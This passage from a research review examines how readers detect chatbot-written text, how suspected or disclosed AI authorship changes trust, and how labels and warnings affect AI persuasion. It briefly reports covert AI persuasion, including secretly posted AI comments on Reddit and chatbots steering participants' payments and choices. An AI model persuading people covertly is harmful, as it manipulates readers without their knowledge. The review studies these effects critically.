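Among participants who got feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial. Those without feedback didn't improve, and several were consistently wrong, presumably because they had noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The group without feedback also tended to assume that the easier extract was the human one. Their odds of a right answer were almost eight times as high when this was true as when it wasn't, compared with about three times as high in the group with feedback. Participants without feedback who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time.

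How often people used AI did not predict success in either group, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with daily users having about twice the odds of a right answer that non-users had, or about half.

### Posts that a chatbot has only refined

Many people ask a chatbot to improve their own drafts. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, studied whether readers notice. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's much smaller Gemma3:4b, rewrite six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. They gave each model four prompts. The plainest was "Refine this post." Another was to fit the post to LinkedIn, a third was to do so without sounding like AI, and a fourth was to do so and add one new idea.

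The 214 participants, all LinkedIn users, each read one original post and three rewrites of other posts. They rated all four for trustworthiness and transparency before anyone mentioned AI. Then they saw the posts again and said whether they thought a human had written each one entirely without AI.

Participants correctly judged whether a post was AI-altered 49.1% of the time, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance. Excluding "don't know" answers, which were counted as wrong, raises the figure to 56.5%. Fifty percent is also a poor baseline, because three-quarters of the posts were rewrites and calling every post AI-altered would have scored 75%. Participants usually assumed a human author, so they were right about 67.3% of the originals but only 43.0% of the rewrites.

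Participants called 43.0% of the rewrites AI-altered, but only 22.4% of the originals, so a verdict of "AI" roughly doubled the odds that a post was a rewrite. They had a slight ability to detect AI alteration, though it was far too unreliable for judging any single post. Joos and colleagues' conclusion that readers cannot detect AI alteration therefore seems a little too strong.

Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't make their rewrites harder to recognise. Participants recognised 44.6% of those rewrites, compared with 38.7% of the ones from the plain prompt. The prompt that asked for a new idea produced the most recognisable posts, at 48.6%. Participants recognised 48.9% of Claude's rewrites and 37.2% of Gemma's.

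On average, rewriting made no detectable difference to the ratings. The rewrites scored 0.016 points higher than the originals for trustworthiness on a five-point scale and 0.013 higher for transparency. For trustworthiness, a true difference larger than about an eighth of a point is unlikely. The test covered only six posts, so the result may not hold for LinkedIn in general.

Ratings did vary with the model and the prompt. Rewrites with an added idea scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.24 higher for transparency than those from the plain prompt, even though the model had invented the idea and no human author had checked it. Gemma's rewrites scored 0.18 points lower for trustworthiness than Claude's. In both comparisons, the more recognisable posts were also more trusted. Most readers probably weren't thinking about AI while they rated the posts, which makes this result less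 odd.

### Why the results conflict

| Readers | Texts | Chatbot's part in them | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people who often write with chatbots | Whole English articles | Everything but the title and subtitle | About 91% each |
| Four people who don't | Whole English articles | Everything but the title and subtitle | About 53% |
| Czech speakers, no feedback | Pairs of 100-word extracts | Continuing a human text in its style | 55.4% |
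| Czech speakers, with feedback | Pairs of 100-word extracts | Continuing a human text in its style | 65.1% |
| LinkedIn users | Short posts | Rewriting a human draft | 49.1% (56.5% without "don't know") |

The first two rows show that recognition depends on the reader, because both groups judged the same 60 articles in their first batch, and the gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of articles. But the practised readers were editors, copywriters and the like, who may read more closely than others whether or not they use chatbots. Milička and colleagues asked only how often their participants worked with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day counts as a frequent user on that scale but gets little practice in judging prose.

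Text length probably also matters. Suppose a chatbot uses one telltale word per 500 words on average, scattered at random. A 100-word extract would contain at least one such word about 18% of the time, and a 700-word article about 75% of the time. Short extracts also leave out the structure of a whole article, including the vaguely hopeful ending that Russell's readers had learned to expect. The Prague researchers removed formatting too. And learning to spot "delve" in English doesn't help a Czech reader recognise chatbot prose in Czech.

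A third difference is how much of the text the chatbot wrote. A model that writes a whole article from a title has to supply its own words, examples and quotations, so its habits are more likely to show. One that continues or refines a human text can borrow much of the human's style. The LinkedIn results support this only in part. Posts were easiest to recognise when the prompt asked for new content, but how closely a rewrite resembled its original didn't predict whether readers recognised it. The rewrites were also 42% longer than the originals on average, so they weren't all light edits.

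The studies are therefore compatible. Practised readers can very reliably recognise a complete article by a familiar model, while ordinary readers can barely recognise a short or partly human text. The studies don't establish how many practised readers there are. Russell's team sought out the five it tested, so their results show that such accuracy is possible but not how common it is. Among 647 Americans surveyed online in November 2024, 13.6% had used a chatbot at least every other day to write or edit messages to other people, which may be a rough guide to how many people had relevant practice at the time.

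### Readers who are not asked

That survey was part of an experiment on what people think when nobody mentions AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed each of the 647 participants one of four emails from an imaginary person called Alex: a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter from a data analyst or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. GPT-4o wrote all four, and the researchers edited them only minimally. They didn't mention AI in the recruitment or the instructions.

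One group rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence, right after reading the email. The researchers told a second group that Alex had written the email alone, "word by word", a third that a chatbot had written all of it, and a fourth that it could be either.

The group that was told nothing rated Alex about as highly as the group that believed Alex had written every word. Their average ratings were 0.43 and 0.39 on a standardised scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that knew about the chatbot gave an average rating of −0.94.

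Zhu and Molnar used these averages to work out how much people suspected. They assumed that a reader who sees a probability p of a chatbot will give a rating that mixes the ratings of the two fully informed groups in proportion:

rating = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

The group told that the author could be either a person or a chatbot gave an average of 0.13, which implies that they put the chance of a chatbot author at about 19%. Even people who had just read about chatbots therefore considered a human author about four times as likely. The implied chance of a chatbot author was lowest for the data analyst's cover letter, at 14.3%, and highest for the nanny's application, at 23.8%.

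For the group that heard nothing, the same equation gives a p of zero or slightly below, with a margin of error that reaches about 6%. If s in the formula for E were 6%, a message would lose at most 6% of its effect, even if it had no effect on suspicious readers.

This estimate comes from ratings, because the researchers never asked this group whether they suspected anything. Zhu and Molnar suggest that some participants may have suspected a chatbot but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, since wrongly accusing a friend can be worse than being deceived. Alex was also imaginary, and people may be more careful with a real applicant who wants to look after their children.

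Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 other Americans and different messages: a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). These participants were no more suspicious than the first group. But this was around mid-2025, when mockery of em dashes and negative parallelism was only just becoming widespread. Unprompted suspicion may well have grown since.

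Participants who often used chatbots were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar wrote in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that even those who used generative AI at least every other day tended to assume a human author. When they learned that a chatbot had written the message, they were slightly more forgiving than people who rarely or never used AI. He told Dolan that the frequent users' lack of suspicion surprised the researchers most, because they had expected experience to make people sceptical.

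Participants also underestimated how common it was to use a chatbot for writing messages. In the first experiment, 45.7% said they had used one in the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. On average, they guessed that 42.4% of Americans and 34.0% of the people close to them had ever done so.

Two differences between the studies may explain why heavy users did so well for Russell and so badly for Molnar. Russell's readers were paid $2 for every article they judged, while Molnar's were reading a thank-you note and nothing prompted them to look for a chatbot. The heavy users also differed, since people who use a chatbot every other day don't necessarily edit its prose for a living.

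The LinkedIn experiment is at most weak evidence against this. In a questionnaire, 64% of participants said they had judged the posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. But they answered it just after a task that asked them to spot AI, so it is hard to know what they had been thinking when they rated the posts. Those who said they had judged the posts this way did rate the rewrites somewhat lower than the originals, but the correlation was weak (−0.18 for trustworthiness).

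### Suspicion in the wild

Customer reviews are one of the few places where readers write down suspicions of AI writing without being asked. In late February and early March 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight Amazon categories. An AI model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book. It flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), and Dibia checked each one. Two made no such claim, including one from 2018 that could only have meant a human ghostwriter.

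The rate for books about generative AI was 35.1%, or 13 of only 37 reviews, and all 13 concerned three titles. In the other seven categories, the rate ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening.

None of these percentages is an estimate of s. Dibia deliberately sampled unhappy customers, drew about half the sample from one-star reviews, and chose the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful. The count leaves out satisfied readers, who presumably complain less about AI, and readers who suspected a chatbot but didn't write about it. Nobody knows how many of the books a chatbot helped to write, so the reviews measure accusations and provide little evidence about recognition.

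The reviews are more useful for showing what makes people suspicious. Of the 36 real accusations, 8 rested mainly on prose style. One reviewer of a book on AI cited em dashes and "three point sentences" as ChatGPT's signature grammar. Seven other accusations rested on shallow content, and 7 gave no evidence. The rest mostly complained of bad writing or pointed to things other than prose, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or a colouring-book picture of a carrot-like figure with leaves growing out of its head.

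Readers were also more likely to blame AI for a shallow book when the book was about AI. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI for the writing, compared with 4.4% for gardening, history and self-help books. Readers of a book about ChatGPT already have ChatGPT in mind, which is close to being asked whether a chatbot wrote it. But chatbots may also have written more of those books. Self-published books drew more suspicion than those from established publishers, which also fits this second explanation.

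Average ratings and bestseller rankings gave little sign that readers suspected AI authorship. The most accused book averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, even though half the critical reviews that Dibia collected for it alleged AI authorship. Accused books also ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others. However, the sample included only bestsellers, so it would miss any books that suspicion had kept off the lists.

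In a field experiment that came closer to real persuasion, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The experiment caused an outcry in 2025, when its subjects learned of it. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that users had never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

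This agrees with Zhu and Molnar's finding, and here the readers had real opinions at stake. The users' silence shows that public accusations were rare or absent, but private suspicion could have been much more common. A user who suspects a bot may stop reading, and on a debate forum it is more natural to answer an argument than to question who wrote it.

### What a single tell proves

How suspicious a reader should be after noticing a tell depends on how common chatbot text is, and on how often the tell appears in chatbot and human writing. The numbers in this example are invented.

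If a chatbot wrote 200 of 1,000 texts, and a feature such as a stock phrase appears in 40% of the chatbot texts and 10% of the human ones, then 80 texts of each kind have the feature. A reader who sees it should therefore raise the probability that a chatbot wrote the text from 20% to 50%. Although the feature is four times as common in chatbot writing, a reader who accuses everyone who uses it will be wrong half the time.

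Now suppose the developer replaces the model and cuts the feature from 40% of its texts to 5%. Only 10 chatbot texts now contain it, along with the same 80 human texts. The probability that a text with the feature came from a chatbot is 10 in 90, or about 11%. This is lower than before the reader saw the feature, so the feature is now evidence that a human wrote the text. Readers who learned it from the old model will go on accusing people, and they will be wrong eight times out of nine.

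Human writing can change as well. If people pick up the phrase from chatbots until it appears in 20% of their texts, then with the old model 80 chatbot texts and 160 human ones contain it, and the probability that a text with the phrase came from a chatbot falls from 50% to 33%. If a feature appears in 40% of both kinds of text, as the em dash might among magazine writers, finding it leaves the probability at 20%, the share of all the texts that chatbots wrote.

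### False accusations

A reader's overall verdict that a text came from a chatbot is also more likely to be wrong when chatbot texts are rare. Over all five batches, Russell's practised readers caught on average 87% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones, but half of the articles they judged came from a chatbot. If a teacher with the same skill marked 1,000 essays of which a chatbot had written 50, she would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 53 others, so more than half of the students she accused would have written their own essays.

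The four readers without practice would do far worse. If a chatbot had written 200 of 1,000 texts, they would flag about 113 of those 200 and about 414 of the 800 human texts. A flag from them would raise the probability that a chatbot wrote the text from 20% to only 21.5%, so it would be almost worthless as evidence.

Some accusations are certainly false. Two reviewers in Dibia's sample, writing in 2024 and 2025, accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, of being AI-generated. One complained that the book read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. These reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean dull or formulaic. People can come to dislike a style because chatbots use it, and then suspect anyone who writes in it.

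Accusers also contradict one another. Dibia's reviewers treated bad grammar and poor editing as signs of AI, while Russell's practised readers took flawless grammar as a sign of AI and small errors as a sign of a human writer. Both groups might be right about the texts they had seen, because cheap or older models may write less polished prose.

The harm an accusation does depends on where it happens. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance among university teachers can become "full-on paranoia", and pointed to lawsuits by students whose colleges had failed or expelled them on suspicion of using AI. He thinks academics may be more suspicious than most people, and he and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes, such as grades or hiring, raise suspicion. If they do, readers will rarely suspect AI unprompted in most everyday messages, but will often do so where a mistake harms the writer most.

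People who accuse a writer of using AI rarely learn whether they were right. A student or novelist who denies it usually can't prove the denial, and the accuser can take it as a lie. Most readers are therefore like the Czech participants who got no feedback. Those participants didn't improve, and they made the most mistakes when they were most certain.

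## What suspicion of AI authorship does to trust

Readers can lose trust in a writer they wrongly suspect of using AI. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed this in *AI-Mediated Communication*, three years before ChatGPT, using short profiles of Airbnb hosts. People had written every profile, but participants who believed that AI had written some of them trusted the hosts of those profiles less.

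The participants, American adults recruited online, each read ten profiles and rated every host from 0 to 100 on three statements: that the host keeps a clean and safe home, will care about a guest's needs, and won't harm, overcharge or scam anyone. The average of the three was the host's trust score. The trust penalty is the difference between the scores the same profile gets from readers with different beliefs about its author. Other researchers ask each reader for ratings before and after mentioning AI, or let readers stake real money on the writer. Readers risk nothing by giving a rating, and Jakesch and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether anyone would refuse to rent from a distrusted host.

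### The Replicant Effect

In the first experiment, one group believed the hosts had written all ten profiles. The other watched a short video of an invented AI system and believed it had written them. Both groups gave an average score of 66.64.

A trust penalty appeared in the second experiment, when participants were told that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the others. They also rated each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". Each step towards AI was associated with a loss of 2.5 points of trust for profiles that earlier readers had found trustworthy, but only about 0.8 points for those they had found untrustworthy. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans who pass for human in *Blade Runner*.

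Those figures are correlations, so readers may also have decided that a host they disliked must have used AI. The third experiment dealt with this by randomly assigning beliefs about authorship. The researchers first had 80 people judge 100 profiles of similar length, then picked the 15 that seemed most like AI and the 15 that seemed most human, all of average trustworthiness. When participants thought that hosts had written everything, the AI-like profiles scored 1.8 points higher than the human-like ones. When the AI-like profiles were labelled "generated", they scored 2.5 points lower, a swing of 4.4 points after rounding.

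The labelled group scored the AI-like profiles 2.4 points lower, and the human-like ones 2.0 points higher, than the group that saw no labels and heard nothing about AI. The increase is too small to distinguish from chance, but if it is real, nearly half of the Replicant Effect came from higher scores for hosts who seemed to have written their own profiles.

A third group guessed who wrote each profile before rating the host. They gave an average of 78.3 to hosts whose profiles they called definitely human and 61.7 to those they called definitely AI. This 16.6-point gap is almost four times the difference that labels produced. Some participants may have doubted the labels, but much of the larger gap probably comes from readers attributing profiles they already disliked to AI.

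### Writers who admit using AI

Schilke and Reimann studied the question in the workplace with 13 experiments on more than 5,000 people, published in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*. Participants judged people who either disclosed that they had used AI for a task or said nothing about it. Disclosure consistently lowered trust. In three of the settings, trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. But in an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say their findings suggest that trust falls even further when somebody else exposes a person's AI use than when the person discloses it.

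They attribute the loss to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning the impression that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect a human to do certain work, and they learn from a disclosure that a human didn't. According to the journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, the effect held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved.

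That last result is the closest these experiments come to testing prior suspicion, but knowing that a chatbot wrote something is different from suspecting it. Most readers in such experiments probably start with no suspicion. Long et al. (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that audiences for professional-quality public health messages didn't suspect AI unless someone disclosed it, much as Zhu and Molnar found with everyday emails. Disclosure then takes readers from no suspicion to certainty. Readers who already half suspect a chatbot have presumably lost some trust in the writer before the disclosure, so the same disclosure should reduce their trust less.

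In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tried to show how the loss of legitimacy works. They asked 94 Americans to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director fired a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and half saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a fall of about 15% and a standardised difference of 0.46. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the disclosure group would trust the director less than one from the other group about 63% of the time, so the penalty is real but modest.

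Participants also rated how typical the director's working practices were, how committed he was to his job and how authentic he seemed. Schilke and Reimann propose that disclosing AI use first makes a person's conduct look unusual, which then leads readers to question their commitment and sincerity. The data fit that order, but the researchers measured these impressions without manipulating them, and they acknowledge that the order is unproven. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because fewer readers would find it unusual enough to question.

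The first Airbnb experiment fits this idea. When every host used the site's AI system, using it was normal and no host lost trust for it. The warehouse participants saw only one letter, but they could compare the director with real managers, who they presumably assume write such letters themselves. However, the Airbnb result could also arise if people who believe that all ten profiles come from the same source rate them against each other, which would hide a penalty that applied equally to all ten.

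### How the loss depends on the message

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of writing in one experiment. In it, 261 Japanese readers judged the imaginary writers of 18 texts, which ranged from a thank-you letter to an encyclopedia entry. Each reader rated four writers and was then told that a percentage of each text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, had been "generated or edited by AI". The readers saw that share of the sentences highlighted and rated the writers again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, apart from small corrections, and the highlighting was random.

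Trust, perceived caring, competence and likability all fell further as the stated AI share rose. The drops were largest for personal messages to friends. Trust in the writer, scored as the sum of six items each rated from −3 to +3, fell 2.0 points further for personal messages than for factual descriptions. Perceived caring, on a scale of the same length, fell 3.1 points further. Trust fell about as much for persuasive writing as for factual descriptions.

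Nakano and colleagues' estimates imply that disclosing AI use lowered perceived competence less in personal and persuasive writing than in factual description. They describe this as a boost, but when a text was said to be about half AI, perceived competence still fell in both personal and persuasive writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving, and some thought better of the author after the disclosure.

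The before-and-after design probably exaggerates these shifts. A reader who answers the same questions twice, with only a remark about AI in between, can easily guess that the researchers expect a change.

Readers also explained their second ratings. Nakano and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort 929 comments by main theme, then checked its work. About 57% of the comments gave a reason for thinking less of the author. Each kind of writing had the same number of readings, so the counts below are roughly comparable across columns.

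| Reason for a lower opinion | Persuading | Describing facts | Exploring ideas | Imagining | Personal messages | Reflecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author less credible or expert | 18 | 39 | 37 | 15 | 7 | 28 | 144 |
| "Mechanical" or unnatural style | 21 | 22 | 22 | 27 | 21 | 19 | 132 |
| Too little effort by the author | 16 | 11 | 19 | 24 | 10 | 23 | 103 |
| Wrong occasion for AI | 25 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 29 | 11 | 82 |
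| Lack of feeling or sincerity | 19 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 22 | 6 | 71 |

The 132 comments about mechanical style came from readers who had already read and rated the same text before the disclosure. One said that afterward it "felt more mechanical". Some may have noticed the style on first reading and mentioned it only when they had a reason to. But others seem to have noticed the tells because they were told about the AI, whereas readers usually notice a tell first and then suspect a chatbot. Complaints about style were also spread fairly evenly over the six kinds of writing, as one might expect if the label was prompting them.

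Telling readers that a text contained no AI could improve the author's standing. In that condition, 58 comments welcomed the news or reported no change, and one reader called the author intelligent, capable and sincere. Nakano and colleagues compare this effect to the premium on handmade goods. It also resembles the possible bonus for the human-like Airbnb profiles.

### Less effort, less sincerity or worse content

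Readers who suspect a writer used AI may trust that writer less because they think the writer made little effort, doubt that the writer means what the text says, or expect AI to produce worse content. Low effort and insincerity should matter most in personal messages and apologies, which people value partly for the effort and feeling behind them. Doubts about content should matter most in factual text, where readers mainly want to know whether the claims are true.

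The readers being compared in these experiments saw the same words, so the content can't have been worse. Readers who aren't told that AI was involved may even prefer its writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs of political opinion and then edit a chatbot's version until it reflected their views. Other people rated the paragraphs without hearing any mention of AI. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted versions 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer than the same writers' own attempts. They also rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier, and the odds of placing a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as high. The writers' political views also seemed more extreme, so the impression wasn't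 wholly flattering or accurate.

Röttger and colleagues then tested trust with money. Each of 802 readers repeatedly received 20p and chose how much to give to a paragraph's writer, who would get three times that sum and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49p where AI had changed the impression of the writer most and 0.58p where it had changed it least. An earlier preprint, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2021), found something similar with suggested replies in a messaging app. People viewed the AI negatively, but it improved how they saw each other. Readers can therefore respond well to AI's wording even when they penalise its use.

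Readers can expect AI writing to be worse even when they don't find it worse. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial bus journey in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of the retellings, which they used in English translation. For each pair, 556 people chose the passage that better matched the intended style. Without author labels, they chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when GPT-4's text was labeled as Queneau's and his as GPT-4's. The passages were the same in every condition, so the labels alone caused the 13.7 percentage point difference between correct and swapped labels.

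Participants were asked only about style, so suspicions of laziness or insincerity gave them no obvious reason to choose the other passage. The labels seem to have changed how good the writing looked. But they also set a celebrated author against a piece of software, and some participants may have deferred to Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, using only AI models as judges, and got the same pattern. The test also measured style preference rather than trust, so it supports the idea that people generally expect AI writing to be worse more than it explains why they distrust a host or a manager.

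In the Japanese comments, doubts about content mainly concerned factual and analytical text. More than half of the 144 complaints about credibility were about text that described facts or explored ideas, and only seven were about personal messages. One reader worried that the author might not have checked what the AI supplied, which is partly a doubt about effort. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) varied how much detail readers got about AI's part in writing news articles and found that not every disclosure created a conflict between transparency and trust.

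In comments on personal messages, readers seemed to care more about sincerity than effort. Complaints about missing feeling were more common for these messages than for any other kind of writing, and complaints about laziness were rarer. This finding is somewhat uncertain because each comment was sorted under only one theme, and a reader who said a get-well letter was the wrong occasion for AI might have had either objection in mind.

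The AI's share of the text also helps to separate the two. Three-quarters of the complaints about effort came from readers who were told that AI wrote or edited at least half of the text. If the share had made no difference, the figure would have been about 55%. But one reader doubted the sincerity of an apology with a stated AI share of only 10%, even though an author who wrote the other 90% was unlikely to have been lazy. That is a single comment, and we can't tell from Nakano and colleagues' ratings how apologies fared on their own, because they grouped the apology with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article under persuasive writing.

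Effort also mattered to one of Jakesch's participants, who called using an AI profile "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about. Others said the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, but few questioned their accuracy.

The warehouse experiment can't show how much of the lost trust came from seeming not to make an effort and how much from seeming insincere. When Schilke and Reimann analysed each impression separately, lower commitment accounted for a 0.63-point fall in trust and lower authenticity for 0.52. The total fall was only 0.43, so the two effects must overlap heavily. People who think a manager is careless evidently tend to think he is insincere too. An experiment could separate the two by telling some readers that the author spent hours revising the AI's draft. This should restore much of the trust if effort is what matters, but less if sincerity is.

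### When readers have only the tells

Nearly all the evidence for a trust penalty comes from people whom researchers had told about AI. A fourth group in Jakesch's last experiment came closest to ordinary reading. These participants were told that AI had written some of the profiles, but they saw no labels and weren't asked to guess which ones.

In this group, the AI-like profiles scored 1.3 points out of 100 lower than the human-like ones, whereas among people who had heard nothing about AI they scored 1.8 points higher. This 3.1-point difference between the groups was statistically significant only in an analysis that allowed for some people giving everyone higher scores than others do, which is sensible when each person rates ten hosts. Most of the difference came from higher scores for the human-like profiles, while scores for the AI-like ones fell by less than a point.

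One reason for the small effect is that the AI-like profiles were hard to recognize. Participants who had to guess rated them only 0.8 of a step closer to "definitely AI-generated" on the six-point scale. In the second experiment, scores fell by 2.5 points per step, which predicts a difference of about 2 points here, fairly close to the one observed. A profile with many well-known signs of AI writing might lose considerably more.

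The AI-like features did no detectable harm among readers who weren't thinking about AI. In 2019, those features included lists of irrelevant information, while colloquial language and personal details seemed human. Few people had learned to associate the AI-like features with chatbots through daily use or mockery. A reader in 2026 may find "It's not just a home, it's a haven" irritating whoever wrote it, and may suspect AI without a researcher suggesting it.

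None of these experiments compared versions of the same message that differed only in whether they contained well-known tells. Joos and colleagues found a weak correlation between AI-like sound and lower ratings, but this doesn't show that the sound caused the lower ratings. A proper test would vary both the tells and whether readers believe that a person wrote the message. Any loss of trust that the tells caused among readers sure of a human author would be due to bad style, and any additional loss among readers told nothing about the author would be due to suspicion of AI authorship.

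## Whether recognition makes people harder to persuade

Labeling a message as AI-generated makes little measurable difference to how much it persuades people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this most directly. In July 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all four messages, and the researchers corrected only factual errors. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

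Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger), and 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (from 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger). Neither difference is statistically significant. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

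The study could still have missed a modest loss of persuasion. It had an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, which is about 30% of the average effect. Based on the intervals, the AI label could have reduced the effect by up to 30% compared with a human label, or by up to 18% compared with no label.

The second limit needs adjusting, because 31% of the unlabelled group already thought that AI had written the message. Another 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. In the formula for E, the label raised s from 0.31 to about 0.95. If that increase of 0.64 reduced the effect by 1.73 points, full suspicion would reduce it by about 2.7 points, so d would be roughly 0.3. For these messages, suspicion is therefore very unlikely to halve the effect, but it could quite possibly reduce it by a tenth or a fifth.

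Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies so that the messages would change people's views enough for a label to reduce the effect. They also told GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement, and they suspect that an AI label would weaken a more personal, human-sounding message more. Older participants did respond somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one. The timing also matters because "delve" had become a joke only a few months before the study, and people had not yet begun mocking em dashes and negative parallelism.

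A label made no difference in live conversation either. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment, support rose by about 13 points with or without an AI notice. The estimated effect of the notice was 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). Of the participants who saw the notice, 97.8% remembered it. But nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without the notice, and 29.5% of those who didn't see one wrongly recalled seeing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues (2025) that addresses this problem, finding that conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human.

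### Warnings about motive

People resist a chatbot's persuasion more when they learn its purpose. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued against this belief over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen, while two others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. One of these two groups saw a stronger warning, which also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

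Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw a blank screen instead of a warning, but by only 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger warning. The stronger warning thus reduced the effect by 28%, with an interval from 16% to 40%, and the milder warning reduced it by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

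A fourth group read a notice that AI models have biases, in no particular direction, which developers try to correct. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly compared with this notice. People apparently resist more when they think a chatbot is against their side than when they merely think it is imperfect.

Orchinik and Rand's warning, which cut attitude change by about 48%, didn't mention parties. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In their second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of fifteen political questions. The warning reduced attitude change by 1.81 points in the first experiment and 3.23 in the second, although the second estimate alone narrowly misses statistical significance. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue. That reduced attitude change by 3.50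 points, only slightly more than the general warning did, so it seems to have been enough to know that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade.

The figure of 48% is less certain than its interval of 37% to 60% suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the average shift by 2.06 points. People without a warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points, so dividing the first number by the second gives a reduction of about a quarter rather than a half. The two methods weight the experiments differently. The percentage could also be too low, because the chatbot always argued against people who started at one end of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. Some of the 8.42 points may therefore be drift, which no warning could prevent.

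In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson called LLMimic, in which people act as a language model in training. They predict words, imitate sample answers and choose the response that a reward system would score higher. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and learn how models use emotional appeals and personalisation. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them without naming a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

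The odds of going along with the chatbot were 42% lower after LLMimic. If half the control group had agreed to pay or booked the promoted hotel, about 37% of the trained group would have done so. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045), and the plausible range in this example is 26% to 49%. The experiment measured payments and choices, which can change without a change in attitude. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably doesn't explain the difference.

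The main counter-evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a GPT-4 model argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version, and by 9.1 points when participants read beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Neither this warning nor presenting the conversation as a debate made a detectable difference. These comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so the data are compatible with a loss as large as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found. But Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of 97% or more that at least half the effect remained.

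The table shows each result as a percentage of the effect without the notice. The ranges for Gallegos, Rauchfleisch and Costello are approximate because their percentages come from dividing the published differences by the average effect.

| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Estimated change in persuasion | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
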